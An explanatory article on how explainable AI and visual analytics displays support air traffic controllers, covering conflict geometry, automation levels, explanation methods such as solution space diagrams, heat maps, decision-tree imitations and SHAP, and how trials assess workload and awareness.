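# Explainable AI and visual analytics for air traffic controllers: effects on workload, situational awareness and safety

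## What does an air traffic controller do, and what do automation levels 2 and 3 mean?

Licensed air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving in good order. They follow each flight on a radar display and speak to its pilots by radio. Research groups have built software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, proposes a solution and, in some designs, sends the instruction to the aircraft. Some of this software learns from recorded traffic, and its users may find it hard to tell how it arrived at a proposal. Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI) is the attempt to show users why the software produced a given result. Visual analytics has a related aim and uses interactive displays to help people explore and reason about the traffic data and the software's output. The practical question for air traffic control is whether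 these aids reduce controllers' workload without weakening their grasp of the traffic or making flying less safe.

### The work of an en-route sector

Much of the research concerns en-route control, which handles flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. En-route controllers mainly find and solve conflicts, whereas tower and approach controllers mostly sequence aircraft for a runway, according to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. A flight cruising level through the sector with nothing in its way may need only two radio calls, one when it arrives and one to send the pilots to the next frequency. An en-route controller can therefore handle more aircraft at once than a tower controller.

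A control centre divides its airspace into sectors and normally assigns two controllers to each. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planner controller works mainly by telephone, agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, looks ahead for problems and suggests a plan, which the executive can discuss and change. The two have equal authority unless local procedures provide otherwise, and each watches the other's actions as far as time allows. This "four-eye principle" is not a formal duty, but SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes it as a good barrier against hazards. In British en-route airspace, a single tactical controller (another name for the executive) normally runs each group of combined sectors, often, but not always, with a planner in support, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En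 Route Airspace* (2026), which describes a simulator for training and testing AI agents. Staffing matters in trials that use one controller alone, because a planner might have caught what that controller missed.

The executive controller repeatedly scans, plans and acts. The controller checks each aircraft in turn, usually for a second or two, and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. Phone calls and radio messages interrupt the scan, which then continues until the controller's next rest break, normally after one or two hours.

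Above all, the controller scans for conflicts. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation, which in en-route airspace is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, used the same two values in a conflict detector for Spanish airspace ("ATM" stands for air traffic management). Aircraft need only one of the two distances between them, so an airliner may pass directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart. When two aircraft seem to be converging, the controller works out their closest point of approach, which is when they will be nearest to each other on their present courses and how far apart they will be. If that distance is less than the horizontal minimum plus a small buffer for uncertainty, and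 nothing yet assures vertical separation, the controller needs to plan how to keep them apart.

A controller can solve a conflict in several ways. One is to assign a different level, but a free one may not exist, an aircraft already at its cruising level often cannot climb, and a descent wastes fuel. Turning an aircraft off its route (vectoring) usually adds distance. A direct route to a later waypoint can have a similar effect on the conflict and may save distance, if the flight plan contains a suitable point. The controller can also change an aircraft's speed or its rate of climb or descent. Controllers often combine these methods, and the best choice depends on the geometry, the wind and the types of aircraft, so two competent controllers may well solve the same conflict differently.

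SKYbrary gives an example of how the pair divides the job. A flight with the callsign IVB995 will enter the sector at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet), and its pilot wants to climb to 400. The planner sees that ABC123 already occupies level 400 and will leave by the same exit point, so sets 380 as the exit level for IVB995. A third aircraft, DJK0905, will cross the path at level 360, so the planner advises the executive to stop the climb temporarily at 340. Some minutes later IVB995 calls in, and the executive clears it to 340. The executive notices that the aircraft is climbing fast enough to go higher at once, consults the planner, asks the pilot whether the climb rate will hold, and clears the flight to 380. Later the planner obtains the next sector's approval for a direct route, and IVB995 climbs to 400 once it is safely clear of ABC123.

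Each of these exchanges follows a fixed form. A clearance authorises a flight to proceed under stated conditions, while an instruction directs the pilot to perform a specific action. The pilot reads back the parts that affect safety, and the controller corrects any discrepancy. The International Civil Aviation Organization codifies this procedure, and the software in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) monitors it automatically. After the readback, the controller must watch the radar display to check that the aircraft does what the pilot agreed to.

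Controllers already have some automated support. Medium-term conflict detection identifies possible conflicts ahead, a "what-if" probe lets the controller test a clearance before issuing it, and monitoring aids point out aircraft that deviate from their clearances. Safety nets back up these planning tools and should not be needed in normal operations. Short-term conflict alert warns the controller of a predicted loss of separation within its warning time, and a separate collision-avoidance system, TCAS, works on board the aircraft. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the roadmap of the European Union's partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes the support controllers get from conflict detection and resolution tools in 2025 as limited. Controllers still give most clearances by voice, and machine learning has a marginal role, in processes that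 are not critical to safety.

Controllers also need to keep some attention free for unusual events during routine work. If an aircraft makes an emergency descent, the controller must immediately scan the airspace ahead of it and turn other flights out of the way, while a colleague warns the neighbouring sectors. A controller who has no attention to spare, or only a vague idea of which aircraft are below, will do this badly.

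### Flow management: the same airspace, a day earlier

Flow managers try to keep sectors from receiving more traffic than their controllers can handle. Working in the control centre, they study the expected traffic hours or a day ahead and look for "hotspots", periods in which the demand on a sector exceeds its capacity. They can then change how the airspace is divided into sectors, hold flights on the ground, or cap how high some of them cruise. TAPAS, the European research project that Valle and colleagues report, built one prototype for flow management and another for conflict resolution, because the two tasks differ so much in time pressure and risk.

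The flow prototype covered the next day's traffic and marked a hotspot where demand exceeded 110 per cent of capacity. A bad choice by its user would probably have led to delay or an overloaded sector, and there was still time to correct the plan. The conflict prototype covered the next 10 minutes and recalculated every 30 seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each are 150 nautical miles apart 10 minutes before they meet, and they cover the last 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds.

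The difference affects how much explanation people want. Flow managers already use CASA, a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates ground delays automatically. Valle and colleagues report that flow managers trust it, even though it is a black box to them, because it solves the imbalances. That finding may not apply to conflict resolution, where a user has minutes to notice a bad answer and missing it could lead to a loss of separation.

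### Workload, awareness, explanation and transparency

Workload is the mental effort a task requires relative to what the person has available. It depends on more than the number of aircraft. Ten flights cruising level on parallel routes may be less demanding for a controller than three that climb and descend through one another's levels, and those three will be more demanding for a novice than for a veteran.

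Situational awareness means perceiving the relevant traffic, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. A controller can see every aircraft on the display without realising that two of them will meet. In SKYbrary's example, the executive controller perceives that IVB995 is climbing and that DJK0905 is level at 360, understands that the climb passes through DJK0905's level, and anticipates that IVB995 will be above it in time. Clearing IVB995 straight to 380, the more efficient option, depended on that anticipation.

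An explanation tells the user why the system proposed or did something. Transparency is how much of the system's inputs, aims and workings the user can see, whether or not the user understands them. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as providing understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. EASA also distinguishes the needs of controllers from those of developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want detailed information about the inside of a model. A controller at work wants help anticipating and understanding what the system does, in a form that suits the operation.

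Researchers often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* ("ATCO" means air traffic controller), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) argue, as earlier reviewers have, that this harms the field. They use "transparency" for what a system is doing and how it works, and "explainability" for why it did that and not something else. A conflict detector that displays the workings of its neural network is transparent, but a controller may learn nothing from it. A detector that reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" gives a reason the controller can understand, even if its maker keeps the inner logic secret.

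The confusion can distort how researchers interpret a trial. ARTIMATION, a European project, compared a bare proposed solution with two richer displays, a heat map of good and bad solutions and a storyboard with a timeline and an alternative. The project treated these as degrees of explanation, but Fennedy and colleagues argue that the displays differed in how much they revealed, which did not guarantee that controllers understood more. If they are right, a poor result for the richer displays is evidence against showing controllers more material, but leaves open whether a good explanation would help them.

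In practice, transparency and explainability are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. The TAPAS conflict prototype gave controllers a table of the aircraft involved, their altitudes and the time of the closest point of approach. Valle and colleagues call this transparency, offered in place of explanation, but Fennedy and colleagues use nearly the same information as their example of explainability *without* transparency. The information shown on the screen is therefore a safer guide to a trial than the term the researchers chose for it.

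### Two scales of automation

European projects describe how much a tool automates using the levels in the Master Plan. The current edition has five levels, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking matches each to a level on EASA's separate scale for AI.

| Master Plan level (2025) | Who finds the conflict | Who chooses the solution | Who carries it out | Matching EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Controller, from information the system has prepared | Controller | Controller | 1A |
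| 1, decision support | System | Controller, with options from the system | Controller | 1B |
| 2, resolution support | System | System proposes one solution; controller approves or replaces it | System, after approval | 2A |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System; controller can override | System, under supervision | 2B |
| 4, confined automation | System | System, within a predefined scope | System; it calls on the controller outside that scope | 3A |

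The plan's own definitions leave detection implicit above level 0, but a system that offers solutions must have found the conflict first.

A tool at each level would handle the conflict between IVB995 and DJK0905 differently. At level 1, it marks the two aircraft and shows the workable options: stop the climb at 340, turn one aircraft, or ask for a faster climb. The controller picks one, speaks the clearance, hears the readback and watches the aircraft comply. At level 2, the tool proposes a single solution, such as a climb to 340. The controller, now a "director" in the plan's terms, approves it or substitutes another, and the tool sends the clearance at the right time if it is still safe. At level 3, the tool selects the climb to 340 and sends the clearance without prior approval. The controller is now a "supervisor", who decides which aircraft to leave to the automation and overrides it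 when it lacks operational knowledge. If another crew has just reported severe turbulence at 340, the supervisor has to connect that report with a clearance the automation is about to send.

Older trials used the 2020 edition, which defined level 2 differently. As Valle and colleagues summarise that edition, the system gives more support at levels 1 and 2 while the human initiates every action, and at level 3 the human moves from leading to monitoring. In their own conflict trials, automatic implementation began at level 3. If approving a solution counts as initiating it, the two editions differ only in who transmits the clearance. That difference still matters, because speaking a clearance and listening to the readback gives the controller another chance to notice a mistake, and under the current level 2 the machine does that step. A good result at level 2 in a project that ended in 2022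 or 2023 is therefore weaker evidence for level 2 as the plan now defines it.

Both levels still exist mostly as prototypes and plans. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045.

EASA uses a different scale, which classifies systems containing machine learning by how much authority a person keeps over them. The evidence EASA requires depends on the level. Level 1 systems assist the user, either by gathering and analysing information (1A) or by supporting decisions (1B). At level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, but the user can intervene in each one. At level 3, the system acts on its own authority, and a person either steps in when alerted (3A) or takes no part (3B). Master Plan level 3, where the controller supervises the tool, therefore corresponds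 to EASA level 2, and Master Plan level 4 corresponds to EASA level 3.

An automation level can change during operations, for instance when part of the system fails and the controller takes tasks back, but EASA assigns an AI level once, according to the system's highest capability. A tool that can choose and send clearances keeps its AI level even on a day when the controller uses it only for suggestions. Ordinary rule-based software has no AI level, however much it does by itself.

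Even the official matching between EASA's levels and the Master Plan's is approximate. EASA reserves level 2B for systems that can share an awareness of the situation with the user and reallocate tasks in real time, and it considers communication between the two paramount. The Master Plan's definition of level 3 contains no such condition. A conflict resolver that sends clearances without communicating with the controller, but that the controller can always override, would seem to fit Master Plan level 3 but not EASA level 2B. EASA's scale is also still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its guidance for comment, extending it to EASA's own level 3. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user.

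Each step up the Master Plan scale takes away work that also tells the controller what is going on. Checking every aircraft once a minute is tiring, but it keeps the controller's picture of the traffic up to date. In SKYbrary's example, the executive controller had just cleared IVB995 to 340 and so had good reason to watch it climb. The supervisor of a level 3 system would have had less reason to look, and might have missed a developing problem or the chance to give a better clearance. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Valle and colleagues report that the Spanish controllers in the TAPAS trials generally feared a slower form of it, in which a controller who only monitors gradually loses the skill to take over. An explanation might restore some of the knowledge that the controller no longer gathers by hand, but reading it also adds work in a busy sector.

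## How do these tools produce and display an explanation?

A controller who receives an advisory may want to know what the problem is, why the tool proposes this solution and why another would not work. Designers can base the explanation on the traffic itself, the solutions the algorithm tried, or a simpler model that imitates the algorithm. Researchers have also scored how strongly each input, or each aircraft, affects a model's output. The choice of source limits which of the controller's questions the display can answer.

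| Display | Material | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Solution space diagram | The traffic problem | What the conflict is, and why not another heading or speed |
| Conflict table with severity bars | The traffic problem, plus the algorithm's ranking of clearances | What the conflict is and what the tool proposes |
| Heat map | The algorithm's search | Why not another path |
| Storyboard | The algorithm's search | What will happen, why not the next-best solution, and how long one can wait |
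| Imitating decision tree | An imitation of the algorithm | Why, and why not another action, if the imitation is faithful |
| Feature attribution | The model's response to its inputs, or an imitation of the model around one case | Part of why: which inputs moved the result |
| Attention scores | Weights inside a model that predicts traffic | What: which aircraft count most in the prediction |

### The geometry of a conflict

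The conflict displays all start from the closest point of approach. Let r be the position of one aircraft relative to another, and v its relative velocity. If both hold their course and speed, the distance between them after t minutes is |r + vt|. The square of that distance is |r|² + 2(r·v)t + |v|²t², which is smallest when

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

Putting this t back into |r + vt| gives the miss distance. The dot product r·v (east component times east component, plus north times north) is negative while the aircraft converge. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart, and their present distance is the minimum from now on. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) uses the same formula but stops the calculation where either aircraft reaches a turning point, because that aircraft then leaves the straight line the formula assumes.

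Suppose aircraft A flies east at 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). Aircraft B is at the same level, 40 nautical miles east and 37 south of A, and flies north at the same speed. B's position relative to A is r = (40, −37), and its relative velocity is v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). The dot product r · v is −320 − 296 = −616, and |v|² is 128, so the closest approach comes after 616/128 = 4.8 minutes. B is then 1.5 nautical miles east and 1.5 north of A, a distance of 2.1 nautical miles. This is below the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum, so the aircraft are in conflict.

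Turning A right by 10° raises the miss distance to about 6.9 nautical miles, while turning it left by 10° gives only about 2.6, which is still a conflict. The results differ so much because, on the present courses, B crosses A's track 3 nautical miles ahead of A. A right turn takes A further behind B, but a left turn has to bring A across in front of B, and 10° is barely enough to do that. A tool that advised "turn A right 10°" could explain the advice quite well by showing three miss distances: 2.1 nautical miles for no action, 6.9 for the advised turn and 2.6 for the same turn to the left.

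### Drawing the forbidden headings and speeds

Nobody wants to repeat that calculation for every possible turn. The solution space diagram shows the results for all headings and speeds at once. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe its construction in three steps:

1. Draw two lines from A that just touch a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B. If A's velocity relative to B points between these lines, the two aircraft will lose separation.
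2. Shift this wedge by B's own velocity. It now covers A's actual velocities, which a controller can change, instead of relative ones.
3. Draw one circle for A's lowest speed and another for its highest, and keep only the ring between them.

Each point in the ring stands for one heading (its direction from the centre) and one speed (its distance from the centre). The part of the ring inside the wedge is forbidden. An arrow shows A's current velocity, and if its tip lies in the forbidden part, A has a conflict.

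In the example, B lies 54.5 nautical miles from A on a bearing of about 133°, and the wedge extends 5.3° to each side, from 127.5° to 138°. A's velocity relative to B points towards 135°, inside the wedge. A 10° right turn would move it to 140°, outside the wedge, but a 10° left turn would move it only to 130°, still inside. At A's present speed, the shifted wedge covers headings from about 075° to 096°. A is on 090°, so it needs to turn right by a little more than 6° or left by about 15°. The diagram also shows that, if the aircraft can fly that slowly at its height, A could slow from 480 to about 430 knots instead of turning, which would take the arrow's tip out of the wedge.

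Each additional aircraft nearby adds a wedge, and the controller looks for the part of the ring that remains free. The diagram shows the traffic problem and explains well why a particular alternative would fail, but it does not explain why an algorithm prefers one workable solution to another. For example, if a right turn of 10° and a left turn of 20° both lie in the free area, the controller cannot see from the diagram why the tool chose one of them. Nunes and colleagues planned to add a short text giving the reason, for instance that one solution keeps the flight closer to its path than another.

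They also list the diagram's limitations. It does not show altitude, so a controller cannot use it to look for a free level. It covers only one manoeuvre, so it shows a turn that avoids B but not when A can turn back to its route. The original design also did not show how much time is left before separation is lost, though a designer can add this by colouring the wedges. All the wedges are drawn on the assumption that the aircraft hold their course and speed.

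Zou and colleagues describe related displays that put similar information on the map. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the places where A would be in conflict if it flew there. The Travel Space Representation marks where a controller could insert one extra waypoint so that A avoids the conflict and then turns back to rejoin its route within an allowed delay. The solution space diagram is the closest to operational use, because the conflict display that the Maastricht control centre introduced in 2024 uses the same construction.

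Nunes and colleagues used the diagram for a second purpose, as input to machine-learning systems. They cropped it to 128 by 64 pixels, rotated it so that the aircraft's heading pointed upwards, and trained neural networks to recommend a change of heading from it. A controller can look at the same picture the network received, but cannot see how the network reached its recommendation. If two networks recommended different turns from the same diagram, the controller would have no way to see why.

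### A table of conflicts and clearances

The conflict prototype of the TAPAS project presents the geometry as numbers in a table. According to Valle and colleagues, it projects each flight along its flight plan, or along its actual course if the aircraft has deviated. Each predicted conflict gets a row, and the controller can hide columns that are not useful. One column lists any earlier conflict or clearance that led to the new conflict. This column comes closest to explaining why the conflict arose, since a controller may not remember that a turn given four minutes earlier caused it.

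The length of each red bar shows how severe a conflict is. It is the sum of two scores, one for how much of the required separation would remain and one for how fast the aircraft are closing. Aircraft A and B would keep 42 per cent of the required 5 nautical miles and are closing at 11.3 nautical miles a minute, about 680 knots. Because the bar combines both scores, the controller needs the other columns to tell whether a long bar comes from a very small miss distance or a very fast approach.

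A second table ranks possible clearances by how likely they are to solve the conflict. The ranking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by repeated trial which actions earn the most reward. The options are to move a flight up or down by one level, change its course by 10° or 20°, change its speed by 7 knots, or send it direct to a later waypoint. The tool shows the predicted conflict and the proposed clearances but doesn't explain their order, so the controller has to work out why "right 10°" might rank above "descend one level". Valle and colleagues left the reasons out because they considered the conflicts and proposals self-explanatory and thought a controller would have little time to consult more information. That is plausible for A and B, but less so for a clearance whose main benefit is to avoid a third aircraft eight minutes later.

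### Showing what the algorithm tried

The ARTIMATION project used a genetic algorithm to resolve conflicts between aircraft and built a display of the algorithm's search. As Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, the algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, each containing one trajectory for every aircraft involved. It scores each candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones so that the search does not narrow too early. It combines and alters these to make the next generation, and repeats the process many times.

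The simplest of the project's three displays shows only the selected solution. It draws the proposed trajectories in different colours, marks the smallest distance between the aircraft, and places the instructions along each path in the order the controller should give them. Hurter and colleagues call this display the black box because it shows the controller what to do without explaining why.

The heat map also shows the trajectories that the algorithm tried before reaching its solution. The software sorts them into good and bad, blurs each one with a Gaussian kernel (a bell-shaped function that spreads a line over its surroundings) and adds up the results. Areas dense with good trajectories appear green, and areas dense with conflicting ones appear red. In one scenario, the map showed that flight AFR3218 could continue or turn left, while KLM1258 and EZY208 had to turn left. The point where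 green changes to red also shows how long the controller can wait before turning each aircraft.

The heat map helps answer "why not this other path?" and looks rather like a solution space diagram drawn on the map. The two can disagree, however, because the diagram is drawn as if every other aircraft will keep its present course, whereas each of the genetic algorithm's candidates may change the paths of several aircraft at once. In the example of A and B, A's straight path is good in every candidate where B turns away and bad where B does not, so a green area for A may be safe only if B turns. Because the algorithm concentrates on promising candidates, an area without colour may also contain a good path that it hardly tried.

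The storyboard presents the same solution as a sequence of pictures, which show the situation as each instruction takes effect. Next to them are an alternative solution, which works but is less efficient, and a "limit solution", which shows what the controller must do if the first one is not carried out straight away. In the case of A and B, a 10° right turn by A keeps them 6.9 nautical miles apart if A turns now, but only 4.9 if the controller waits two minutes. Shortly before the two minutes are up, that turn stops being enough and A needs a sharper one. From a storyboard, the controller can see how urgent the decision is and why the solution was chosen over the alternatives that the designer included, but not why it was chosen over any others.

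Hurter and colleagues distinguish three levels of explanation and place all of this at the lowest, which is description. At the next level, a user could predict what the system will do, and at the highest, the user could correct its errors. The controllers who tried the richer displays did not simply prefer them to the plain one.

### A decision tree that imitates a neural network

The TAPAS flow-management prototype had to resolve hotspots across Spanish airspace for a whole day, with more than 6,500 flights, and had neither a search record nor a simple picture of the traffic available. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) treated each flight as an agent that chooses, every 10 minutes of simulated time, to add between 0 and 10 minutes to its ground delay. A flight outside all hotspots earns a reward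 that shrinks as its delay grows, while a flight inside one receives a penalty proportional to the time it spends there.

All the flights share one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a "Q-value" for each possible action. The Q-value is the total future reward expected after taking that action. Each flight takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network calculates these values through several layers of 512 units each, and people can't tell from the values why it favors an action.

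Kravaris and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate the first. They recorded the network's Q-values over 400 simulated runs and built decision trees that predict those values, one tree for each of the 11 delay options. Each branch of a tree tests one condition, such as whether the flight's existing delay is below 3.12 minutes. The training method adds a branch only if a statistical test gives enough evidence that it improves the predictions. To explain a decision, the software follows the flight's path through the tree for the chosen delay and lists the conditions it met. Kravaris and colleagues call these the arguments for the decision. The conditions the flight met in the tree for a different delay are the counterarguments.

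One flight received one extra minute of delay. The arguments for it were that the flight was in three hotspots, that the first and third fell in the same period of the morning, that it already had one minute of delay, and that it would spend 19 minutes in its first sector. The arguments against it were the sectors of the first two hotspots, the periods of the second and third, and the existing minute of delay. Kravaris and colleagues remove the factors that appear in both lists and conclude that the decision depended on the number of hotspots, the timing of the first, and the time spent in the first sector.

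This covers both "why" and "why not something else", at least in form. A flow manager may still find it hard to use, because the list describes the flight but not the demand in each sector, which determines whether one more minute would help. The lists can also be long, with 24 to 35 conditions on the deepest path, depending on the tree. Each list covers only one decision, so flight IBE3340, which accumulated 100 minutes of delay in 23 steps, has 23 lists.

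The project built its visual analytics tools around this difficulty. An overview shows sectors as columns and hours as rows, with a bar in each cell for the number of flights. A red line marks the capacity in each hotspot, and darker shades of grey stand for longer delays. The user can compare two or three solutions side by side. A more detailed view follows the flights through one sector, with the sectors they come from shown above it and the sectors they go to shown below. The user can select a flight there and open a table of its decisions, with one row per step. Each row shows the range that each condition allows and the flight's actual value, so someone checking the system can see whether similar circumstances led to similar delays.

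### Why an imitation can mislead

The explanations describe how the trees make decisions, and they apply to the neural network only to the extent that the trees behave like it. Researchers call this fidelity, and Kravaris and colleagues measure it as the share of decisions in which the trees and the network choose the same action. Fidelity ranged from 89.5 to 98.2 per cent, depending on the day, the type of solution and the number of days of training data. When one set of trees was tested on two days that were not in its training data, fidelity was between 92.1 and 95.3 per cent.

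These figures are high, but at 90 per cent, one decision in ten comes with reasons for an action that the network did not choose. The software can detect these cases because it has both choices, and it could withhold the explanation. It is worse when the two models agree for different reasons. Suppose the network delays certain flights because of a hotspot in their second sector, and in the training data those flights all leave before seven in the morning. A tree that tests only the departure time will agree with the network every time. A flow manager who reads "departs before seven" as the reason will wrongly expect a later departure to avoid the delay. Measured fidelity cannot reveal this problem as long as the hotspot and the early departures occur together.

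An average can also hide where the errors are. If most decisions are to add no delay, an imitation that always chooses "no delay" will score well but get every decision to add a delay wrong, and those are the decisions users mostly want explained.

One solution is to replace the neural network with its imitation after training, as *XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) does for the same Spanish flow problem. The imitation is a set of boosted decision trees, whose outputs are added together. It learns alongside the network and supplies some of the values from which the network learns. Because the trees make the decisions once training ends, an explanation of them describes the system in use.

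Agreement between the two models during training averaged 88.5, 81.9 and 90.9 per cent on the three test days. The trees' estimates were quite accurate, with average errors between 0.2 and 2.1 on Q-values of around 200. Small errors can still change the decision when two actions have nearly equal values, which may be why the agreement was not higher. The explainable version performed slightly worse than the ordinary network in most respects. On 14 July 2019 it left an average of 7.0 hotspots unresolved, against 4.8 for the ordinary network, and delayed flights by an average of 13.5 minutes instead of 10.7. On 5 July the two were almost equal.

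The boosted trees are also not very easy to read, because there are many of them and they are up to 45 levels deep. Kontogiannis and Vouros had to calculate how much each input contributed to the Q-values. For one flight, they compared the contributions for a two-minute delay with those for no delay. The inputs that most favoured the delay were the sectors of the last and first hotspots and the time in the last sector. Kontogiannis and Vouros also tried simpler trees with a linear formula at the end of each path, which a person could have followed more easily, but these failed to solve the problem at all.

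### Scores for inputs and for aircraft

Feature attribution methods calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The two best-known general methods, SHAP and LIME, work with almost any model. They are well suited to predictions of how long flow restrictions will delay a flight, because the output is a single number.

SHAP shows how much each input moved the prediction for one flight away from the model's average prediction. Suppose the average predicted delay is 6 minutes. For this flight, the prediction is 12 minutes with only route congestion included, 10 with only the weather, and 22 with both. Congestion adds 6 minutes if it is included first and 12 if it is included second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 9 minutes. Weather adds 4 or 10 minutes, so SHAP credits it with 7. The average prediction plus these two contributions equals the predicted delay (6 + 9 + 7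 = 22). With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be included, or estimates that average.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the flight's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula only needs to approximate the model near this one flight. It fits badly where the model's output jumps, for example when one more aircraft turns a busy sector into a hotspot. Kontogiannis and Vouros avoided LIME because it assumes linearity, and they think SHAP can have trouble with outliers. Both methods show which inputs moved the prediction, but not whether changing an input would shorten the real delay, since a model can rely on an input that merely tends to accompany delays.

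A saliency map is a cruder kind of attribution. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a deep Q-network to steer one aircraft across a 40 by 40 nautical mile square, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At every step, they calculated how much the highest Q-value would change if each input changed slightly. The coordinates of the no-fly zone had the largest effect as the aircraft passed close to it, and the target had the largest effect afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal.

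The set-up gives reason for caution about that reading. The no-fly zone never moved, so the network could not learn the effect of moving it, and its sensitivity to those coordinates may be partly an accident of training. The calculation also uses only the best action's Q-value, so it shows what that value depends on but does not explain why a left turn scored higher than a right turn.

Attention scores assign weights to whole aircraft, which is closer to how controllers think. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict where aircraft near Incheon airport in South Korea would fly next. The network turns each aircraft's recent trajectory into several lists of numbers, including a "query" and a "key". To score the influence of other aircraft on a chosen one, it multiplies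 the chosen aircraft's query with each aircraft's key and rescales the results to add up to one. The scores determine how much information from each aircraft goes into the prediction.

Chai and colleagues follow one arrival, AC3, for five minutes on the evening of 14 March 2023. At first, AC2, the aircraft ahead of it on the same route, has the highest score. AC8, which comes in from the opposite side, has a low score, but this rises sharply after a shortcut puts AC8 ahead of AC3 in the landing order. When AC4 later leaves the flow, it gets the lowest score.

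A controller would probably agree with this account of which aircraft mattered, but it doesn't explain any advisory, because the model only predicts trajectories. Chai and colleagues consider it an open question what the scores mean and how they relate to a controller's attention. One could test the scores by removing AC8 from the data and checking whether AC3's predicted path changes. A high score that passed this test would be much better evidence of influence than the score alone. The scores are also relative. They add up to one, so AC2's score may fall only because AC8's has risen.

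### Reinforcement learning and readable algorithms in 2026

In the most recent work, researchers combine several of these methods or try to make them unnecessary. In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) built three kinds of explanation for agents that learn to resolve conflicts in simulation. The first uses SHAP to show which surrounding aircraft most influence the agent's decision. It resembles attention scores, but it applies to a system that takes actions.

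The second is an "action heat map", which differs from the heat map in ARTIMATION. It shows which actions the trained agent would choose in different situations and where its choice changes. For example, one could move aircraft B around the map and colour each position according to whether the agent would turn aircraft A left, turn it right or leave it alone. A user who wonders why the agent turned A right can see how far B would have to move for the decision to change. The colours come directly from the agent, not from an imitation of it that might be inaccurate. But a flat map can vary only two quantities at a time, and the pattern may look different if a third aircraft is present.

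Hamm's third method changes the agent so that a readable rule decides whether one part of the system should steer the flight along its route or another should take evasive action. The display shows which part is in control. The rule fully explains the switch between them, but not why the evasive turn that follows is 20° rather than 10°.

Other designers avoid learned networks. Zou and colleagues turned the solution space into a path-planning algorithm. The algorithm marks the points on a grid that the aircraft could fly to next from its current position. It excludes points that would require too sharp a turn, lie too close to be a separate waypoint or cause too much delay, as well as those in the "shadow" of a prohibited area or a predicted conflict. For each remaining point, it adds the flying time so far to the time for a direct flight from there to the destination, then continues from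 the point with the lowest total. It repeats this until it reaches the destination, leaving a tree of all the options it evaluated.

The controller can follow that tree to find out why the algorithm rejected a path. If A's destination lies due east, paths on both sides of B can solve the conflict, but the left turn has to be more than twice as large, so the left path would normally take longer and the algorithm would prefer the right. The answer to "why not left?" is then the longer flying time, taken directly from the search. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per path in a Dutch sector, so a controller could try alternatives without waiting. It assumes level flight, constant speed and instant turns.

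Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, simplify the choices an agent has to make. Their agent, Mallard, works in airspace where aircraft follow predefined routes, and mainly has to choose a lane and a level for each aircraft. It builds its plans from a library of strategies that draws on expert knowledge, and checks them in a simulation that includes uncertainty. A plan can be explained by naming the strategy used, in terms a controller already knows. The drawback is that Mallard works only where the airspace has such routes.

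Even a readable algorithm can produce more explanation than a busy controller has time to read. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes an interface that shows the automation's state, what it proposes and who is responsible for each task, with only a brief cue about the reason. Veyrié and Kebir held workshops with expert controllers, partly to work out how selective those cues should be. Zou and colleagues likewise accept that only tests with controllers can establish whether people understand their algorithm.

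## How are workload, situational awareness and trust measured in controller trials?

Before testing a tool with controllers, researchers have to decide which effects on the controllers' work matter and what would count as evidence of them. European projects do this through the human performance assessment process, which the SESAR research programme developed between 2010 and 2014 for all kinds of new air traffic systems. Specialists first work out which claims about the tool need proof, then choose their measuring instruments.

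### From a list of tasks to a report

Biede and Pelchen-Medwed (2017), in *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR*, describe four steps:

1. Human-factors specialists find out what the project will change. They read its documents, question its developers, and record the present way of working, the proposed one and the assumptions behind it.
2. They work out what the changes could mean for the people affected, select the claims that need proof and plan how to test them.
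3. They carry out the plan, which may include task analyses, workshops and real-time simulations, and turn the results into recommendations and requirements for the design.
4. They bring the findings together in a report and judge whether the project is ready for its next phase.

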